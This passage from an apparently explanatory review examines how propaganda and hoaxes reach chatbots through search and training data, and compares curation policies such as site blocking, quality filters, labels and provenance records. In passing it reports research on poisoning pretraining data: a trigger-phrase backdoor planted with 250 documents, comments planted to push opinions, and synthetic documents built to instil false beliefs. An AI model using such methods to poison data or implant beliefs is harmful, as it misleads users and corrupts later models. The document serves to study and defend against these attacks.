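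To find out which warning models miss, researchers could invent another disease and give a model the abstract alone, the full paper, or an abstract that includes the admission. They could then remove the scientific errors from some versions and the fictional university from others. Repeating the test with bixonimania would show little, because any search now finds articles explaining the hoax.

### Training, search and changing products

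Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax to show how material from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, ends up in language models. The dates suggest that at least some of the early answers came from search. Chatbots were describing the disease in April 2024, the month the first preprint appeared and before the second existed. Developers need much longer than a month to collect text, train a model and release it. The blog posts were slightly older but probably still too recent for most training. When a question named the disease and mentioned blue light, a chatbot could also have built its answer from the user's words.

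Similar reasoning applies to the monastery in NPR's audit. Russia shelled it in June 2026 and the researchers asked about it in mid-July, so the chatbots almost certainly relied on search. For older claims, we can't tell from an answer alone whether the model learned the claim in training or retrieved it. Even a citation isn't conclusive, since the model may have learned the claim in training and then cited a page that repeats it.

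DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looks for more direct evidence that models were trained on propaganda. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned them, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, had a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. Instead, DFRLab tested the model on an older RT article promoting the false story about US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times during 2023. When DFRLab gave the model the opening sentence, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word.

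A page in the archive doesn't necessarily affect a model. Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Pages from a Chinese network were often archived without their text because it loaded only after a browser ran the site's code.

Completing an RT article also doesn't show that a base model treats the article's claims as true. Base models continue text, so the model may only have memorized the article. DFRLab predicts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models, and cites a 2025 experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. But the researchers in that experiment trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is easier than changing a model's answers about a war that many other documents describe.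 To test whether a model treats the claims as true, researchers would have to ask it about the laboratories in neutral words, with search turned off.

Auditors could separate the effects of training and search by asking the same model each question with web access on and off, and saving the pages it retrieved. Companies don't always offer that choice, and the products change between tests. A name such as Copilot or Gemini covers a series of models, search systems and hidden instructions. In a few extra tests, Alyukov and colleagues found signs of variation between versions of the same brand. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said that it had updated some of its answers. Repeating those questions would measure these fixes as well as any general improvement.

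Like several of the retrieval experiments, these audits use only false claims, so they can't detect over-discounting. To measure it, auditors could also ask about stories on Pravda sites that other outlets haven't yet confirmed, such as early reports of Russian losses, then check the answers once reliable reports show which stories were true.

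## Curation studies: removing, keeping or labelling doubtful text

A developer who doesn't want a model to repeat the Pravda network's claims could try to keep the network's pages out of the training data. Curation means choosing what goes into that data. To handle text of doubtful accuracy, a developer can block whole sites, filter pages with a quality classifier, or keep everything, with or without labels.

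### Four policies and 10,000 pages

The fringe article with the correct VAERS figure and the hospital note with the false advice about cold milk would fare differently under each policy:

- **Block sites.** The figure disappears with the rest of the fringe site. The advice stays, because nobody blocks a hospital.
- **Filter pages by quality.** Each document stays if its writing resembles text the developer likes. Whether its claims are true makes little difference.
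- **Keep everything.** Both claims stay, and the model gets no sign of where either came from.
- **Keep everything with labels.** Both claims stay, but the correct figure carries a bad label and the false advice a good one.

To compare the policies, suppose a corpus has 10,000 pages that each make one claim. Well-rated sites supply 9,000 of the pages, and 95% of their claims are true. Poorly rated sites supply the other 1,000, and 60% of their claims are true. The corpus therefore has 9,150 true claims and 850 false ones. Suppose also that the quality classifier passes 80% of pages from well-rated sites and 50% from poorly rated ones, whether or not their claims are true.

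| Policy | True claims lost | False claims kept | False share of the remaining pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block poorly rated sites | 600 | 450 | 5.0% |
| Filter by quality | 2,010 | 560 | 7.3% |
| Keep everything | 0 | 850 | 8.5% |
| Keep everything with labels | 0 | 850 | 8.5% |

Blocking sites gives the cleanest corpus, but more than half of the false claims were not on the blocked sites. The quality filter removes more true claims than the other methods, including 1,710 from well-rated sites.

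Labelling improves on blocking only if the model weighs the labels against other evidence. If the model ignores them, labelling has no effect. If it rejects every claim with a bad label, it loses the same 600 true claims that blocking would have removed and still accepts the 450 false claims with good labels.

The table overstates how many true claims a model loses through blocking if some of those claims also appear elsewhere. If well-rated pages repeat 500 of the 600 true claims, the model loses only 100. It would still see the VAERS figure, because MU Health Care published it too, but it would miss an early report of a Russian loss that appeared only on a pro-Kremlin site.

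### Blocking sites and topics in TildeOpen

In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe an unusually strict version of blocking. Their model, from the Latvian company Tilde, has 30 billion parameters and covers 34 European languages.

Bergmanis and colleagues first removed sites on public and custom blacklists, including the Pravda network and outlets under European Union (EU) sanctions. They treat this step as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice. The EU has banned the distribution of several Russian state-controlled outlets since March 2022, and national regulators have added more sites.

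The remaining Russian text still contained strongly anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the researchers sorted it into 200 clusters using software that groups documents by the words they tend to share. They then deleted clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Their reason is that Russian law suppresses one side of the debate on these subjects. People who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine can face up to 15 years in prison, and a December 2022 law restricts what people may publish about LGBT rights. In the reliability formula, *a* is close to 1 for a statement that supports the war, because a site in Russia would probably publish it whether or not it was true. Even a thousand such statements are weak evidence, and the shortage of opposing statements doesn't show that Russians agree.

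This is a good argument for discounting official claims, but a weaker one for deleting whole subjects. Filtering by subject can also remove an exile's article against the war, or a forum post by someone who risked prison to write it. Those statements have a low *a* and deserve more weight than the propaganda around them. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that strict filtering may lose social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums.

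Nobody has measured how much the filter helps. The researchers did not train a second model without it, because that would have cost too much, and they ran no systematic tests of political bias. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. They justify the filter partly by citing NewsGuard's audit of the Pravda network's influence on chatbots, but Alyukov and colleagues later found a much lower failure rate.

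The topic filter also covers only Russian. Filtering in other languages relies on blacklists, and the lists tested in SWARM caught only 35% of the documents that supported propaganda narratives. Bergmanis and colleagues reason that media in other languages express a wider range of views, so the training data in those languages should at least include the opposing arguments.

### Sites that remove themselves

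Website owners also influence what developers collect. Many use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone, though compliance is voluntary. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) checked these files on 3,369 news sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as reliable and 710 that it rates as sources of misinformation.

Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of reliable sites block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share of reliable sites was 23% in September 2023. Between 40% and 50% of reliable sites block Common Crawl's crawler.

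Suppose 40% of the pages on well-rated sites in the invented corpus become unavailable, while all the fringe pages stay. The developer loses 3,420 true claims before applying any policy, and the false share rises from 8.5% to 10.5%. Licensing deals with publishers could restore some of the missing text. Without such deals, a developer who keeps every available page starts from a collection already skewed toward poor sources.

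### Whose writing a quality filter keeps

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes how a typical quality classifier works. A developer picks a set of documents considered good, trains a program to tell them apart from ordinary web pages, and keeps the web pages that the program scores as most similar to the good set.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3. The filter favored text resembling Wikipedia, books and articles popular on Reddit. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers, and those from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. The separate effects were modest. Scores rose by one percentage point with each doubling of local home values, and all the school and area characteristics together explained 14% of the variation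 in scores.

Opinion pieces that used words like "I" or "you" also scored five points lower, other things being equal, and those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. If the same preferences hold elsewhere, a patient's own account of a side effect would be at a disadvantage against an impersonal but medically inaccurate article.

Gururangan and colleagues also scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores. Passing the filter was therefore almost no evidence that a news article came from a reliable outlet. If the classifier in the invented corpus passed 80% of pages from each kind of site, it would discard 1,830 true claims and leave the false share unchanged at 8.5%.

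Developers use these filters because they improve models in other ways. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently curated text. Removing the 9% of a web collection that scored lowest for quality improved question answering by an average of 2.5%, even though it left less text for training. It also made toxic output more common. The filter gave low scores to academic and biomedical writing, so a strict threshold could remove specialized knowledge that a model could learn from few other sources.

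Newer classifiers often score a page's educational value, but style still affects the result. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Average scores from three classifiers rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 5. Depending on the classifier, 5–7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Some rewritten pages may have deserved a higher score for clarity, but the new style made none of their claims truer. Anyone with a chatbot can rewrite doubtful text in this way to make it look somewhat more credible.

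### Filters that try to judge accuracy

Accuracy is still not a standard criterion for filtering training data. Li and colleagues don't score it in the *CuraWeb* filter, which cut their collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a recent model's safety filters, which target duplicates, sexual content and personal information.

*Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of English and French models, is an exception. Its criteria for quality include "factual reliability and use of credible sources". The developers had a language model rate the quality of 500,000 documents, then trained a small classifier to reproduce the ratings. The classifier's F1 score of 75% measures its agreement with those ratings, not with the facts. The classifier processes one document at a time and can't look anything up, so its assessment of accuracy probably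 depends largely on how reliable the document sounds.

A classifier that really could detect false claims would be worth having. If it caught 60% of the false claims in the invented corpus and mistakenly removed 4% of the true ones, it would keep 340 false claims and lose 366 true ones. Both figures are lower than with blocking. The developer would still have to decide whether removing 510 false claims is worth losing 366 true ones.

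It would also have to keep pages that mention a false claim to refute it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) found that most of the pages its filter for harmful pages wrongly flagged were reporting on harm.

### Text that the host did not write

Site ratings and page scores both treat a page as the work of its host, but many pages have a public discussion section where other people can post. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied whether text from these outsiders can survive the usual crawling and curation. They simulated the process on archived pages and posted nothing on live sites.

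Most of the text was lost during processing, but some reached the finished collection. The estimated share is 0.13% of crawled pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one modern training collection. In separate experiments, small models trained on planted opinions about companies favored the promoted company. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations weakened this preference, especially in the larger models.

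A false comment beneath a newspaper article gets the newspaper's domain rating, though the newspaper's staff didn't write it and may never have read it. A source label above the document would make this worse by naming the newspaper as the source of everything below. Some false comments come from deliberate campaigns, and others from readers who believe what they post. Curators could score comment sections separately from the article or remove them, though removal would also lose comments that correct mistakes in the article.

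### Whether models benefit from seeing bad text

A model that has never seen a kind of bad text may be worse at recognizing it. Longpre and colleagues found this with toxic text, meaning text that is insulting, threatening or obscene. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were the worst at identifying toxicity. They also did worse at question answering, but that may be because the filter had removed up to 39% of the training text, leaving them less to learn from.

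In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added text from the message board 4chan to a clean web collection. They kept the amount of clean text constant and trained models with 1 billion parameters on mixtures with up to 25% 4chan. Then they tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, from one of their two tests.

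| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Training on 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic and the treated models less toxic. The researchers suggest that a model trained on more toxic examples represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress without disturbing anything else. Consistent with this, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity identified toxic text more accurately when the model had been trained on 4chan. The advantage shrank when 4chan text made up much more than 10% of the training data.

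Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) got a related result with harmful requests in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of web text, gave them the same safety training, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics to see whether the safety training lasted.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Pages of every safety level | 38.8% |
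| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages, plus unsafe pages rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Removing all the unsafe pages made the model slightly easier to misuse. Adding rewritten versions of those pages helped more than keeping the originals. For example, a web page that showed a postcard of a lynching with almost no comment became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.

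### From toxic text to false claims

These results only partly carry over to false claims. Toxicity is usually visible in the words, so a model can learn a general way to recognize and avoid it. But the advice to drink cold milk looks like any other medical advice, so a model needs to know something about esophagitis to reject it. Adding more false medical advice to the training text would not supply that knowledge. Li and colleagues leave testing whether their result extends beyond toxicity to future work.

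The rewriting result is more promising. A model that wasn't trained on a popular vaccine myth can't recognize it when a user brings it up. Rewriting a page to explain what is wrong with the myth keeps the claim in the training data and adds the correction that the original page lacked. Whoever rewrites the page has to know the correct answer, so the method suits well-known myths better than new rumors.

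Damage from training on false text may be hard to repair later, which is a reason for caution about keeping such text. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matched true ones. In a game about capital cities, a model earned points for a decision that depended on its factual answers. Correcting the model with true documents restored the answers but not the decisions, so a developer who checked only the answers would have missed the remaining problem.

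They also used Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of people arrested for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Some trained models did not retain the inflated number but still generated claims that people had been arrested for arson. Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately. The misleading wording led models to generate claims of arrests even when the training text kept the number at 24. A filter that checked only the figures would have passed those posts.

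False text can also teach a model about its subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered information about biological threats from training data, then added deliberately false documents on the subject to try to reduce the model's knowledge further. The false documents gave no clear benefit over filtering alone. When used in fine-tuning, they often raised the filtered models' scores on related knowledge tests.

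Removal also has limits. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators still produced unsafe pictures after a filter had removed every picture it considered unsafe from their training data. Later fine-tuning on safe pictures further raised the rate of unsafe pictures. Images differ greatly from factual claims, but a text model might similarly assemble a false claim from true information that no filter would remove.

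### Warnings in the training text

Developers who keep doubtful text can put a warning in it. Maini and colleagues inserted a special tag at random points in unsafe pages, and had the finished model avoid continuations likely to lead to the tag. Together with the rewritten pages and other additions, this reduced the success rate of harmful requests to about 8%. The rate was about 30% when they introduced the tag only during later fine-tuning. Early labeling seems to work much better, at least for content that a classifier can recognize from its text.

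A warning may do much less for false claims. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to their synthetic documents that the text was meant to make a model believe something false. When asked, the model easily recognized from the notice that the documents were untrustworthy. Yet the notice weakened belief only in the most outlandish claims, not in the more plausible ones, where readers most need help.

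A stronger version did stop the model from believing the false account. The researchers summarized the account in advance and trained the model to pretend that it was true. This resembles the more specific inoculation prompt that Dubiński and colleagues tested. But a curator who can write such a summary already knows which claims are false and could correct or remove them. A domain rating gives far less information, since it applies equally to the true and false claims on a site. Metadata conditioning has made pretraining more efficient, but no one has shown that it makes models doubt false claims from poor sources.

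### Signed records and dataset audits

Provenance records offer more precise information than a site's name. The best-known standard, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attaches a signed record called content credentials to a file. The record can state which person, organization, device or program produced the file, when, from what earlier files, and with what edits. It also contains a hash, a short code computed from the content that changes if the content does. The signer signs the record with a private digital key, and a certificate identifies the key's owner.

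To check a credential, a program recomputes the hash and verifies the signature. If someone added the line about cold milk after the hospital signed the discharge note, the hash would no longer match, but the check would succeed if a doctor wrote the line before then. A fringe site could also validly sign its vaccine article. A valid signature is evidence about who signed a file and what they recorded about its history, but it doesn't show that the file's claims are true.

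A missing signature is weak evidence of forgery until most publishers sign their work. If *Le Point*, which was imitated in a fake video, signed 90% of its videos and a forger couldn't copy its signature, the likelihood ratio of genuine to fake for an unsigned video would be 0.1. If the magazine signed only 5%, the ratio would be 0.95, which is almost no evidence.

Content credentials are spreading mainly in pictures and video. Leica, Sony and Nikon sell cameras that can sign photographs, and OpenAI attaches credentials to images its models generate. Web articles seldom have them. The curation methods of TildeOpen and *CuraWeb* use web addresses and extracted text, and a signature over the original file can't verify text extracted from it.

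Dataset provenance audits examine whole collections instead of single files. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that includes Shayne Longpre, traced more than 1,800 datasets used for fine-tuning. It recorded each dataset's sources, creators, license and later uses. Popular hosting sites omitted the license for more than 70% of the datasets. A later audit of 14,000 websites, cited by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, found growing restrictions on AI crawlers and mismatches between sites' stated policies and their technical settings.

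These audits mostly address permission and credit. They can show that a dataset's medical answers came from an anonymous forum, which helps in estimating reliability, but they don't check the answers. The EU's AI Act now requires some documentation, under rules for general-purpose models that have applied since August 2025. Bergmanis and colleagues describe their sources and filters in detail partly for that reason. Even so, readers can't use a summary of a collection to work out which page a model learned a particular claim from.

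### Training a model to name its source

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to train a model to identify which training document each fact came from. They gave each of 100,000 synthetic documents about invented people an identifier and continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on them. They then used half of the documents to train the model to answer questions and cite the right identifier, and tested it on facts from the other half.

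Placing the identifier once, at the beginning or end of each document, worked poorly, but repeating it after every sentence worked better. With repetition, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first-choice citation was right for 47.3% of those answers. The training text also became about 80% longer. Another method needed less training compute. It put the identifier at the end and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

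A model that can name its source lets a user open the document and judge the claim. The user might find that the figure of 10,483 came from a fringe site, then look for it in VAERS. Ordinary labels may not allow this, since the models in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tag experiments probably didn't recall a claim's source when they answered.

However, about half the citations were wrong, so the method could also make a fringe site's claim look credible by crediting it to a hospital. Each fact also appeared in only one document, apart from reshuffled copies that the researchers added to help the model learn. On the web, the same claim may appear on a thousand pages, and a useful citation would have to identify the original instead of a copy.

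Khalifa and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. To reduce the overhead, they suggest applying the method only to sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. Claims from doubtful pages would then have no citation, even though those are the claims whose origins users most need to know.
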